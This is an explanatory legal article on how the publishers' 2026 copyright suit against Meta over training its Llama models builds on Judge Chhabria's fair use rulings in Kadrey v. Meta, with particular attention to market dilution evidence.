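# How the May 2026 publishers' suit against Meta builds on Kadrey v. Meta

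## The two lawsuits and the copyright law behind them

*Elsevier v. Meta Platforms* is a copyright lawsuit over the text that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used to build its AI models. Five publishers (Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill) and the novelist Scott Turow filed it in federal court in Manhattan on May 5, 2026. They accuse Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of copying millions of books and journal articles without permission. The case has since moved to California, where Judge Vince Chhabria signed an order on October 22 declaring it related to an older suit over the same family of models, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026). Under that court's rules, the same judge ordinarily hears related suits.

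The older suit is *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta's training on thirteen authors' books was fair use, a defense that allows some unlicensed copying. He also wrote that other plaintiffs with better evidence could often win. The publishers quote that opinion in their complaint.

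### The authors' suit

Kadrey began in July 2023 in the Northern District of California, the federal court for the San Francisco area and Meta's home district. By that December the plaintiffs were thirteen authors, including the novelists Richard Kadrey and Junot Díaz and the comedian Sarah Silverman, and Meta was the only defendant. Their *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2023) concerned Llama 1 and Llama 2, the first two versions of Meta's large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a user's prompt. Its only claim was that Meta had copied their books for training from Books3, a file of 196,640 books taken from Bibliotik, a pirate library (an online collection of unauthorized copies). The plaintiffs had originally made other claims, including negligence and unjust enrichment, but those did not survive the early motions.

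By January 2025, the *Third Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2025) had expanded the case again to cover every version of Llama and added the allegation that Meta passed pirated books on to strangers while downloading them. There were still thirteen plaintiffs, but Lysa TerKeurst and Christopher Farnsworth had replaced Michael Chabon and Ayelet Waldman. The plaintiffs amended the complaint again in the spring of 2026, as MLex's *Authors file fourth amended US copyright complaint against Meta over LLaMA* (2026) reported.

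The authors want damages, a declaration that Meta infringed their copyrights, and an injunction. Chhabria said in 2025 that he was not quite sure what they wanted him to forbid. They also hope to represent everyone else whose work went into Llama, so Kadrey is a putative class action, meaning that the court has not yet approved the group as a class. Meta acknowledges in court that it copied the authors' books but argues that the copying was fair use.

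### The publishers' suit

The new plaintiffs are five publishers, one author and his company. Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *Cell*. Cengage and McGraw Hill sell textbooks, while Hachette and Macmillan are trade publishers whose lists run from romance novels to travel guides. Turow writes legal thrillers and is suing together with S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc., which holds his copyrights. They too have filed a putative class action, on behalf of other owners of registered copyrights in books and journal articles.

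The publishers' *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) covers more models than the authors' suit did at its start. It includes Llama 1 through Llama 4, the programming model Code Llama, and Muse Spark, which belongs to a newer line of Meta models. It also covers the products that run on these models, such as the AI features in WhatsApp and Meta's smart glasses.

The publishers ask for money, and they can choose either statutory damages or their actual losses plus the profits that Meta and Zuckerberg made from the infringement. A court awards statutory damages within a range set by Congress, and the owner need not prove the size of its loss. The publishers also want an injunction, the destruction of all infringing copies under the court's supervision, and an accounting in which Meta would have to identify the copyrighted works it trained on and explain how it collected and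 processed them. The accounting would have some value to people outside the case, because Meta named its data sources when it released Llama 1 but withheld them for Llama 2, citing competition.

### Two exclusive rights, and where training makes copies

Copyright gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce it and to distribute copies to others. Downloading a pirated novel involves the reproduction right because it makes a copy, while uploading one involves the distribution right. In Kadrey, Chhabria insisted on treating the two separately, which is why one half of a file transfer can be lawful when the other is not. Copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas or style, a limit that comes up constantly in AI cases. A program does not infringe merely by imitating a thriller writer's style.

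To see where reproduction happens, it helps to know roughly how engineers build a language model. The model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. In Chhabria's description, the exercise is to take a passage, remove a word, have the model predict it, and make an adjustment depending on whether the prediction was right. The computer repeats this billions or trillions of times. All of that requires text, and the text goes through several stages:

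1. **Download.** Engineers first need the material on their own machines. Meta got some of it by torrenting, which means downloading files in pieces from other users, usually while uploading pieces to others. Other material came from ready-made copies of a large part of the web.
2. **Cleaning.** They throw out duplicates, menus and cookie warnings and save what remains as new files. The publishers allege that Meta also used this stage to delete copyright management information (CMI), meaning the copyright notice, the author's name and similar details, from pirated books.
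3. **Tokenization.** Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or smaller units, and stores it in a form that the model can process.
4. **Loading into memory.** The computer reads the tokens into working memory, again and again, while it adjusts the parameters.

The publishers allege that each of these steps made a new unauthorized copy, and that Meta copied the training material again for each new model. It is unclear how far a court will agree with them about the later steps. The question hardly mattered in Kadrey, because Meta did not dispute that it had reproduced the books. The number of copies becomes important if a judge is willing to require a separate justification for one of them, most likely the download.

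Books were a small part of Meta's training data by volume. For Llama 1, Meta reported 85 gigabytes of books, while the publishers put CCNet, Meta's filtered selection of web pages, at 3.3 terabytes. Meta's engineers still wanted books, which are long, consistent in style and structure, and usually edited. These qualities help a model work with long stretches of text.

### The four fair use factors

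Without an exception, most of this copying would plainly infringe. Fair use is that exception, and in section 107 of the Copyright Act Congress told judges to consider four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask mainly whether the use is transformative, that is, whether it has a new purpose or character or simply takes the original's place. Commercial motives count against the copier, though less when the use is highly transformative.
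2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Imaginative writing generally gets stronger protection than factual writing. A novel and a research article on liver tumors therefore do not start out level, which could matter in a suit where textbook and journal publishers are plaintiffs.
3. **The amount used, in relation to the whole work.** Developers ordinarily train on entire books, so on its face this factor does not help them.
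4. **The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.** The usual worry is that people will take the copy, or what the copier makes with it, and not buy the original.

Judges decide how much weight each factor deserves in a given case instead of tallying them, and they may consider factors outside the list. The underlying concern is whether the new use is likely to replace the original in the market and so weaken the incentive to write. For that reason, the Supreme Court in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) called the fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use," and Chhabria follows that view.

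With language models, the first and fourth factors can favor opposite sides. A program that edits emails and translates documents is very different from a novel, which makes the copying look transformative. But the same program can also write novels cheaply and in large numbers. Human-written works may lose sales to these competing AI-written works, even if none of them copies an existing work. This harm is called market dilution.

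Chhabria expects that a company that loses on fair use would usually pay copyright owners to license the works it had been taking for free. It would not necessarily have to withdraw its models.

### Who must prove what, and when

Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the party that invokes it bears the burden of proof. A copyright owner must first show that it owns the work and that the defendant copied it. The defendant must then justify the copying. The burden applies to the defense as a whole, so Meta can lose on one factor and still win the case. Copyright owners may still have to identify the markets they say are at risk, as the federal appeals court in New York wrote in 2024 in a case that Hachette, one of the present plaintiffs, and others had brought against the Internet Archive.

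On paper, these rules favor the publishers, but they also favored the thirteen authors, who lost at summary judgment. Both sides had asked for this ruling, which a judge gives without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that matters. At that stage, a party can no longer rely on the allegations in its complaint. Meta had offered evidence for its defense, so the authors needed enough evidence of their own to leave a jury something to decide. Chhabria found that they had almost none on market harm. If there had been a real dispute, a jury would have settled the facts, and he would then have decided whether those facts amounted to fair use.

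A complaint starts a lawsuit. It gives the plaintiffs' account of what happened, usually written before they have seen the defendant's files. The publishers therefore claim personal knowledge only of matters concerning themselves, and plead everything about Meta "on information and belief." If a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true when ruling on that motion and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

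The allegations about web data show how much can change between the two stages. In January 2025 the authors alleged that Meta had probably gathered large numbers of copyrighted books through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the data away. Five months later Chhabria reviewed the sources of the training data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 and wrote, without noting any dispute, that only Books3 contained any of the works at issue. The publishers now make a similar allegation about their own works. They say that C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, contains text from a website of the pirate library Z-Library and from the subscription service Scribd. They may well be right about their works, even though the claim failed for the authors' works, but it is still only an allegation.

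Documents already support other parts of the complaint. The publishers quote a Meta employee who thought that the best training resources were "definitely books," a message Chhabria quoted in 2025 from an exhibit in Kadrey. The publishers will still have to put such material into evidence in their own case, but unlike most plaintiffs, they knew when they filed that it existed.

### The six counts, set against Kadrey

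Holland & Knight (2026) summarized the publishers' complaint as two principal theories, willful copyright infringement and the removal of CMI. The complaint itself has six counts, divided by act, right and defendant. The comparison below relies on three of Chhabria's rulings. The first is the fair use opinion. The second, *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), disposed of the authors' CMI claim two days later. The third, *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), reviewed the remaining claims.

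| Count in the publishers' suit | Defendants | Closest claim in Kadrey | Outcome or status in Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Downloading by torrent (reproduction) | Meta and Zuckerberg | Part of the direct infringement claim | Meta won on fair use, June 2025 |
| 2. Downloading web scrapes (reproduction) | Meta and Zuckerberg | No separate claim | The web data held none of the works at issue |
| 3. Copying in training (reproduction) | Meta and Zuckerberg | Direct infringement, the "training claim" | Meta won on fair use, June 2025 |
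| 4. Uploading by torrent (distribution) | Meta and Zuckerberg | Distribution claim | Undecided as of March 2026 |
| 5. Contributory infringement | Zuckerberg only | Contributory infringement claim, against Meta | Allowed into the case in March 2026 |
| 6. Removal of CMI | Meta only | CMI claim under the same statute | Meta won, June 2025 |

Two of the similarities between the suits are weaker than they look. The authors treated downloading and training as parts of one claim, and Chhabria's fair use ruling covered both. They later asked for permission to appeal the downloading part before the rest, and he refused, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *kadrey v meta*, a page on a blog that follows these suits. The publishers describe downloading and training as "separate and distinct acts of reproduction," which presumably leaves them room to argue that the download was unlawful even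 if the training was not.

The fifth count is for contributory infringement, which means intentionally causing or helping someone else's infringement. The authors' claim of the same name concerns different infringers. They allege that Meta helped other users of the torrent network infringe by uploading pieces of books to them, while the publishers allege that Zuckerberg encouraged Meta itself to infringe. The publishers plead this count only as a fallback, in case the court finds that he did not infringe directly under the first and fourth counts.

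## What Judge Chhabria decided in Kadrey v. Meta

Meta's wins in Kadrey on downloading, training and CMI all stem from the 40-page fair use opinion that Judge Chhabria signed on June 25, 2025. His CMI order followed from that opinion because, if the copying was fair use, there was no infringement for the missing notices to conceal.

The thirteen authors argued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Meta's copying could not be fair use, and Meta argued that it had to be. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of books whose copyrights the authors hold. Chhabria concluded that only the second fair use factor, the nature of the works, favored the authors. The other three favored Meta, though he gave it the fourth, market harm, with obvious reluctance.

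### Why training was "highly transformative"

Under the first factor, Chhabria compared the purpose of the books with that of Llama. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, and they use Llama for many other tasks. The authors hardly disputed this, and their testimony helped Meta because several of them had used language models to find recipes, get tax or medical advice, or do research.

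A group of law professors supporting the authors made a better argument. They said that training a model on a book is like a person reading it, which is what books are for. Chhabria replied that a model trains by guessing missing words, which is not how people read. He also compared Meta to a professor who copies a book for a student. The professor's copy helps one person, whereas Meta was building a tool that anybody could use to produce more writing. The tool's ability to produce writing also worried him under the fourth factor.

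Chhabria found the authors' own arguments weaker. They pointed out that Llama does not comment on their books as a review or parody would, but commentary is not the only purpose that can justify copying. They also argued that Llama's ability to mimic their styles shows that it merely repackages their books. But copyright does not protect style, and Chhabria saw no sign that Meta had built Llama to produce books that compete with theirs.

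In a footnote, he wrote that training a model designed to write substitutes for the books it was trained on could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one, since "transformativeness isn't an on-off switch." He still expected such training to be somewhat transformative. A plaintiff with evidence that Meta wanted its models to write substitutes could therefore weaken Meta's position on the first fair use factor, but probably not win that factor.

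### Money and pirated copies

Meta lets people download Llama for free, but it told the court that it expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Meta wanted Chhabria to disregard the expected revenue, and he refused. But he found the use so transformative that the revenue did not change the result on the first factor. He added that such revenue could matter a great deal in a case where the copying did harm the market.

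Chhabria thought both sides had overreached in their arguments about the pirate libraries. The authors argued that fair use requires starting from an authorized copy. A federal appeals court had suggested as much in *Atari Games v. Nintendo* (1992), but Chhabria believed that court had misread the cases it relied on. He wrote that calling the download piracy and stopping there assumes the answer, because a fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful.

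Chhabria also rejected Meta's argument that the source of its copies was irrelevant. The source might matter because it could show bad faith, but courts disagree about whether a copier's bad faith has any place in fair use. Chhabria doubted that it does, because the copier's morals have little to do with whether the new product replaces the old one, and he did not think it would change the outcome here in any event. He took more seriously the possibility that Meta had helped the pirate libraries stay in business, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue. That would have counted against Meta, but the authors had submitted no evidence of it.

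Chhabria accepted that downloading a book and training on it are different uses, but he judged the download by its ultimate purpose. Since training was transformative, he concluded, so was the downloading that led to it. As an example, he said that a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library solely to write an article about pirate libraries would almost certainly be making fair use of them. The authors objected that Meta had made some of its copies for other reasons. It downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to see whether the books were worth training on, and it later checked other downloads against publishers' catalogues to see whether licensing was still worth pursuing. Chhabria considered testing the books a reasonable first step toward training, and the authors conceded that Meta had also trained on the copies it checked against the catalogues. He added that fair use does not require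 a copier to make as few copies as possible.

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had taken a different approach in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the company that makes the Claude models. He treated the acquisition of pirated books separately from training and ordered a trial over them. The facts also differed, because Anthropic had kept its pirated books in a permanent library for uses beyond training. In 2025 Chhabria wrote that the Kadrey authors were wrong to want the download considered on its own. He sounded less certain in July 2026, when he refused to let them appeal the point early. He called the issue "a difficult one" and wrote that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point," according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). Those remarks offer some encouragement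 to the publishers, who plead the download as a separate count.

### The books themselves, and how much Meta took

Only the second factor favored the authors. Meta had argued that it used the books just for their "functional elements." It cited two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in favor of companies that had copied a video game console maker's code to learn how to build compatible products. Chhabria disagreed. Meta said that its models learn from word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax, and he pointed out that writers express themselves through these elements.

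Chhabria contrasted training a language model with Google Books, the searchable database of scanned books that a federal appeals court in New York approved in 2015. Google Books only has to find the words a user types in, so it would work just as well if the books were gibberish, whereas a language model needs to train on good prose to produce it.

The authors got little from this win, because the second factor rarely decides a case and counts for less when the copied works have already been published. But Chhabria used the same finding again under the fourth factor, when he explained why competition from AI-written books differs from competition in the console cases. He also said that the nonfiction among the authors' books made no real difference, since copyright protects the way a writer states facts. Publishers of textbooks and medical journals will want to quote that, though the works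 in this case were mostly novels, memoirs and plays.

Meta won on the third factor even though it had copied every book in full. The test is whether the amount copied is reasonable for the purpose, and everyone agreed that models improve with more high-quality text, so a whole book improves a model more than half of one. Chhabria also doubted that the amount mattered in this case, because Llama could not give its users any meaningful part of the books. But the argument about quality also works against Meta. As he noted in another footnote, if whole books help Llama write better, they also make it a stronger competitor to the people who wrote them.

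### Three kinds of market harm

Since the first factor favored Meta so strongly, the authors had to win the fourth decisively. Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- Llama might repeat the book's text to users, but no expert in the case could get more than 50 words of any of the authors' books out of it.
- Authors might lose the fees that AI companies would otherwise pay to train on their books, but he ruled that copyright does not entitle them to that market.
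- AI-written books might dilute the market for human ones, which he thought could often be a winning argument, but the authors had no meaningful evidence of it.

With better evidence, the arguments about repeated text and dilution could succeed in another case. Better evidence would not help the argument about licensing fees, at least before Judge Chhabria, because he rejected it as a matter of law.

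He also had to consider whether the copying benefited the public, and found slightly in Meta's favor on this point. He gave little weight to Llama's help with tax returns, because the benefits that matter most in copyright relate to new creative expression. But he thought training on books would probably make Llama better at helping people write, and more useful to researchers developing software. Meta suggested that a ruling against it would stop the development of language models, and he called this "nonsense."

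### Holding and dictum

Lawyers divide a judge's opinion into holding and dictum. The holding is the decision on the questions the judge had to answer, and the reasoning needed to reach it. Everything else is dictum, however forcefully the judge puts it.

Chhabria held that, on the evidence before him, Meta's copying of these authors' books to train Llama was fair use. Yet on the first page of the opinion he asks whether it is illegal for companies to train on protected works without permission, and writes that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes." Near the end he predicts that plaintiffs in similar cases "will often win" if they have better evidence of market effects. He needed neither statement to rule for Meta, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World labeled the remark about most cases as dicta on the day the opinion came out. Thomson Reuters, whose editors summarize opinions for lawyers,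 also left that remark out of the five holdings listed at the head of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Four of the five concern the individual fair use factors, and the last is that Meta's copying was fair use.

Chhabria explained that his broader remarks drew on a general understanding of AI, but that courts have to decide cases on the evidence the parties give them. He also qualified his predictions, saying that a developer that trains a model for nonprofit work in medical research or national security might win even if the model diluted the market somewhat, and that authors whose books face no real competition from AI might lose.

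Chhabria's view that dilution counts as market harm is harder to classify as holding or dictum. Meta had argued that competition from AI-written books is irrelevant unless those books themselves infringe. Chhabria rejected this over several pages and only then found that the authors had no evidence of dilution. He could have reached the same result from the lack of evidence alone, so this part is probably dictum as well, although a later plaintiff can fairly describe it as his answer to an argument that Meta made. The licensing ruling is a holding, because lost fees were the authors' main theory of harm and Meta could not have won without defeating it. The part of the fourth-factor ruling that most helps the publishers is therefore the part with the least formal weight.

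Meta used this distinction in a June 2026 filing opposing the early appeal (Meta, 2026). The authors had relied on Alsup's description of this kind of piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing." Meta answered that, in the next sentence, Alsup had said he need not decide the case on that rule. A defendant can make much the same argument about Chhabria's "most cases."

The dictum is not binding, but it can be useful to future plaintiffs because Chhabria explained which argument he found promising and what was missing from the Kadrey plaintiffs' proof. By June 2026, as Meta told the court, plaintiffs were pursuing the dilution theory in related cases before Chhabria and in numerous suits against other AI companies. The dictum also matters to the publishers because Chhabria now has their case.

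### Whom the ruling binds

The fair use ruling binds Meta and the thirteen authors but not the millions of other people whose work Meta may have used, largely because of Meta's own choice. In a proposed class action, the plaintiffs often ask the judge to certify the class before anyone argues the merits. If the judge agrees, a later ruling generally binds every class member who has not opted out. Meta proposed starting with the named authors' individual claims instead, and Chhabria accepted. He explained that a defendant that does this may avoid the expense of fighting over a class, but if it wins, everyone else can still sue it for the same thing.

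By November 2026 two law firms had filed five nearly identical suits against Meta on behalf of 292 authors, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. In the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the Kadrey authors argued that Meta's choice gave up a defendant's usual right to object to "one-way intervention," in which people wait to see whether the plaintiffs win before deciding to join the class. They said Meta had therefore accepted the risk of having to defend itself again in other suits.

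The Kadrey plaintiffs had asked to represent a class from the start, and in June 2026 they were still asking. Chhabria had not certified one, and Meta said he had signaled doubts about whether he would. His remark that "this is not a class action" has caused some confusion. *Fair Use and AI Training*, a memorandum by Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, treated Kadrey as a suit about the named authors' works alone and contrasted it with Bartz, a putative class action.

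The ruling does not bind other judges. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges, or even the same judge in a later case, and only a higher court can settle the law for them. Alsup and Chhabria work in the same district and disagreed in rulings issued within two days of each other. In October 2026 a third judge there, Eumi Lee, heard fair use arguments in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic, and she may follow either of them or neither.

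The case is not over, even for the thirteen authors. They can appeal the fair use ruling once there is a final judgment. The ruling also left open their claim that Meta distributed their books by uploading pieces to other people while torrenting. Neither side had properly asked for a ruling on that claim, and Chhabria thought the evidence was incomplete. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025) reports that at a hearing in November 2025, he told the authors' lawyers he wanted to "make it very clear" that they had lost on training and that only distribution remained. He has since let them add the claim for contributory infringement. Under the schedule in the *Joint Case Management Statement*, he will hear the next summary judgment motions on February 25, 2027.

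### Reactions in 2025

Meta treated the ruling as a straightforward win. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge* reported that Meta spokesperson Thomas Richards said the company appreciated the decision and called fair use "a vital legal framework" for AI. In a longer version of the statement (SiliconANGLE, 2025), Meta also praised open-source AI models but did not mention Chhabria's view that most companies doing the same thing would be breaking the law.

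The authors' lawyers focused on Chhabria's comments about other cases. Boies Schiller Flexner, one of their firms, said the court had ruled that AI companies which train on protected works without permission or payment "are generally violating the law," yet had ruled for Meta. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* quoted the firm as respectfully disagreeing with that outcome. The firm's summary presents dictum as a ruling, since Chhabria only predicted how other cases would come out.

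The Authors Guild (2025), a professional organization for American writers, similarly wrote that Meta had won "only on technical grounds." This understates the authors' loss. A plaintiff who reaches summary judgment without enough evidence loses on the merits, and unless an appeals court reverses the ruling, the thirteen authors cannot bring the same training claim again. The Guild is right that Chhabria rejected much of Meta's legal argument. It welcomed what he wrote about dilution but objected to his rulings on licensing fees and on the download, which it expected an appeals court to overturn. It also thought he had asked for too much proof that Meta's downloads helped the pirate libraries, arguing that such sites self-evidently gain from supplying a multibillion-dollar industry.

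In *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open*, Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to circulate widely, also opposed most of Chhabria's reasoning, though it agreed with the result. It argued that he "invents a new theory" of market harm that extends copyright to any work that competes in the same genre. It doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of one company's model on one book's sales, and it predicted that licensing money would go to large publishers and do little for ordinary authors. Some of its criticism goes too far. For example, it argued that parody and criticism would fail Chhabria's test, although he had written that lost demand from a hostile review or parody does not count.

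Commercial lawyers and the trade press focused more on what plaintiffs would do next than on whether Judge Chhabria was right. The word "roadmap" appeared in Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) and in notes from two law firms, Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs is fair use* and MBHB's *Copywrong*. Levi and colleagues warned against reading the ruling as a sweeping endorsement of fair use and expected many plaintiffs to start collecting evidence of dilution.

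One criticism of the opinion is that Chhabria pressed the dilution argument when the authors had barely raised it. American judges generally decide the arguments that the parties bring them. The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. It came up in part of one expert's report, which they cited briefly when they answered Meta's motion. At the hearing on May 1, 2025, Chhabria asked repeatedly whether AI-written work could flood the market, and he then devoted pages of the opinion to the subject.

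Meta at least had a chance to respond. Its lawyers argued at the hearing that dilution does not count, as did law professors supporting Meta in a brief, and Meta won anyway. The authors were arguably worse off, because fact-gathering had ended in December 2024 and by the hearing it was late to begin studying the market for literary fiction or comic memoirs. But they had some warning, because Meta had pointed out in its motion that they had no evidence of lost sales. They replied mainly that lost sales were irrelevant because their case was about repeated text and licensing fees.

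## Market dilution: AI-written books competing with human ones

The publishers pleaded market dilution from the start, avoiding the Kadrey plaintiffs' biggest omission. They allege that Llama "is flooding the market with AI-generated substitutes" for the works Meta copied. Judge Chhabria has already written that such harm can defeat a fair use defense, but the publishers have so far pleaded only some of the evidence he said he would want to see.

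### Why Chhabria counts dilution as harm

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court said that only market substitution counts as harm under the fourth fair use factor. A cruel parody may put people off the original song, but those lost sales don't count because people don't buy the parody in its place. Chhabria argued that sales lost to an AI-written romance novel do count, because a reader who buys it instead of a human-written romance has substituted one for the other, even if the two books share no plot, characters or sentences. He called this "indirect" substitution, a term he took from an article by the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, who had argued that this kind of substitution should not count.

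Meta objected that market dilution had never made a difference in a fair use case. Chhabria explained that it had never been large enough. Judges usually compare an original with a single later work, and one loosely similar novel takes few sales from the original. A language model lets people produce millions of competing works with very little time or creativity. Judges must also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and Chhabria thought no other use of copyrighted works had "anything near the potential to flood the market."

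Judge Chhabria expected the damage to vary a great deal from book to book. Readers who want Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* will probably not settle for an AI-written biography of Lyndon Johnson, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson could lose sales. AI-written mysteries are unlikely to hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to continue writing. Chhabria thought news articles and gardening books were especially exposed, because their readers mainly want clear and accurate information. He was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

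By this reasoning, some of the new plaintiffs are much more exposed to market dilution than others. Turow, the only individual author among them, is famous, so his readers probably look for his name. Hachette's travel guides are more like the gardening books. Elsevier's journals are harder to classify, because a library pays for *The Lancet* to get new research findings, and a model cannot supply those by writing more articles in the same style.

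Chhabria also specified that the harm should be measured against a world in which AI companies had not trained their models on copyrighted books. That world would still contain language models. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might also produce thousands of novels, and any sales lost to those novels would not result from unlicensed copying. Only the additional harm done by a model trained on copyrighted books therefore counts against the company. Chhabria presumed that a model trained without them would write noticeably worse, because the evidence in Kadrey showed that books improve a model's creativity and its ability to write at length.

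### What was missing in Kadrey

On dilution, the Kadrey plaintiffs cited an expert report that mentioned articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon. Judge Chhabria asked what those books were and whether they competed with Sarah Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence. The plaintiffs had not analyzed the markets for their own books.

Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible short-term effect on sales of the authors' books or other books in the training data. This is fairly weak evidence. Market dilution that builds over several years would not show up soon after the release of one model, and other companies' models were available both before and after. Chhabria noted that Meta had not ruled out future harm. But Meta's evidence was enough because the authors had no data to counter it.

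The authors replied that a judge could infer the harm. The federal appeals court in New York had done so in 2024, in the case that Hachette and others brought against the Internet Archive, even though the publishers had no sales data. Chhabria thought the comparison failed because the Internet Archive gave readers identical copies of the books for free. It takes only one inference to see harm there, which is that some readers will take the free copy. To find that Llama harmed the authors, he would have had to infer five things:

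1. People can use Llama, and not just some other model, to write competing books.
2. They will use it for that.
3. Consumers will buy those books instead of books by human authors.
4. Consumers will buy them instead of the plaintiffs' books in particular.
5. Llama is meaningfully better at writing them because Meta trained it on copyrighted material.

Chhabria thought it likely that Llama would harm the market for books. He just wasn't willing to assume it.

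### What the publishers allege

The publishers begin by quoting Chhabria's passage about the "literally millions of secondary works" that the technology can generate. They also quote a 2025 report in which the U.S. Copyright Office warned that AI-generated content poses "a serious risk of diluting markets" for works like those in the training data. The Office reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model was trained on. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but concluded that the wording and purpose of the Copyright Act justify the inquiry. The Office also thought that material written in a similar style could cause harm. Judges may find the report persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Neither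 the Office nor Chhabria was describing measured effects of Llama.

The publishers' first evidence about Llama itself is a user who boasted of getting "a 100-chapter fictional book" from a single prompt to Llama 3.1. The user also celebrated that it could write entire textbooks and wondered whether anyone would still need the old kind. This is some evidence that Llama can write at book length, which Chhabria had said was not a foregone conclusion. The publishers do not allege that anyone sold the 100-chapter book or that it was good.

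The publishers don't name the AI model used in their other examples of people writing books with AI. One writer released three books in three months and left an instruction in the published text asking the AI to "rewrite" passages to be more like a named author's work. Another published 171 books in seven years and made a similar mistake. That period began well before Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, so Llama cannot account for all of those books. The publishers also allege that AI-written books on Amazon "materially displace human-authored works," but they give no sales figures.

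The publishers made the travel guide themselves, or had someone make it for the case. Becky Lomax writes for Hachette's Moon series, whose guides are supposed to read like notes from a trusted friend. Asked for a "Lomax-inspired travel guide" to Watkins Glen, a state park she has not written about, Llama produced what the publishers consider a convincing imitation of her voice. Its answer to a further question stated that its training data included "her published works."

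A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, because it can generate one about a well-known author whether or not it is true. Meta's records would be a better source. The choice of park also weakens the example, because the fourth factor concerns the market for the copied work, and a traveler going to Watkins Glen would not have bought Lomax's guide to somewhere else. The publishers argue that Llama's version would compete with any guide that she and Hachette might later produce. An AI-written guide to a park she has already covered would have been a more direct example of competition with the copied work.

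### The self-help study

The only statistic in this part of the complaint comes from what the publishers call a 2026 study of Amazon's "Success" subgenre of self-help. They say AI likely wrote about three-quarters of the titles. Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, did the study, and *77% of all "Success" Self-Help Books on Amazon are Likely AI* (Fraiman, 2026) describes its method. PPC Land's *Amazon's self-help market drowns in AI-generated content* says the study was published on January 28, 2026.

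Originality.ai collected all 844 available books in the subcategory that were published between August 31 and November 28, 2025, written in English, sold in paperback on Amazon's American site, and rated at least four stars on average. The company ran its own detector on each book's sales description, author biography and sample pages. The detector flagged the sample pages of 651 books, or 77%, as likely AI-written, and classed 180 as likely human. Fraiman gave no error rate for these results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how readers voice suspicions about AI in reviews of nonfiction, cautions that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

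The publishers add that many of the titles appeared "within a narrow time window" under the names of hundreds of nominal authors. But Originality.ai chose all 844 from a three-month period. The books had 773 authors, only 29 of whom had more than one title in the sample. Fraiman also wrote that real people who use AI are more common than invented authors in this subcategory, unlike in some others.

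The bigger problem for a dilution claim is that the study has no sales data, since dilution depends on how many copies people buy, not how many titles are listed. Its closest measure is the number of customer reviews, which averaged 26 for the likely AI-written books and 129 for the human ones. A few reprinted classics, such as Wallace Wattles's *The Science of Getting Rich* from 1910, inflate the human average, but without the 13 most-reviewed titles the human books still averaged more reviews, 17 to seven. AI-written titles may therefore fill the category without selling much. Originality.ai also did not identify the models that wrote them. An earlier count by the company, which also counted titles rather than sales, found that 82% of herbal-remedy books published in the first nine months of 2025 were likely AI-written, at least in part, as reported in The Week's *Beware! that herbal remedy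 book in Amazon wishlist* (2025).

### How to measure the loss: an invented example

Suppose that Hachette publishes a guide to a popular national park. All the numbers here are invented.

| Situation | Copies sold per year |
|---|---|
| No language models exist | 10,000 |
| Models exist, but none trained on copyrighted books | 8,500 |
| Models exist and trained on copyrighted books | 7,000 |

Hachette sells 3,000 fewer copies than it would without AI. But under Chhabria's comparison, only the 1,500-copy difference between the last two rows matters. The other 1,500 are lost to guides that AI could have written anyway.

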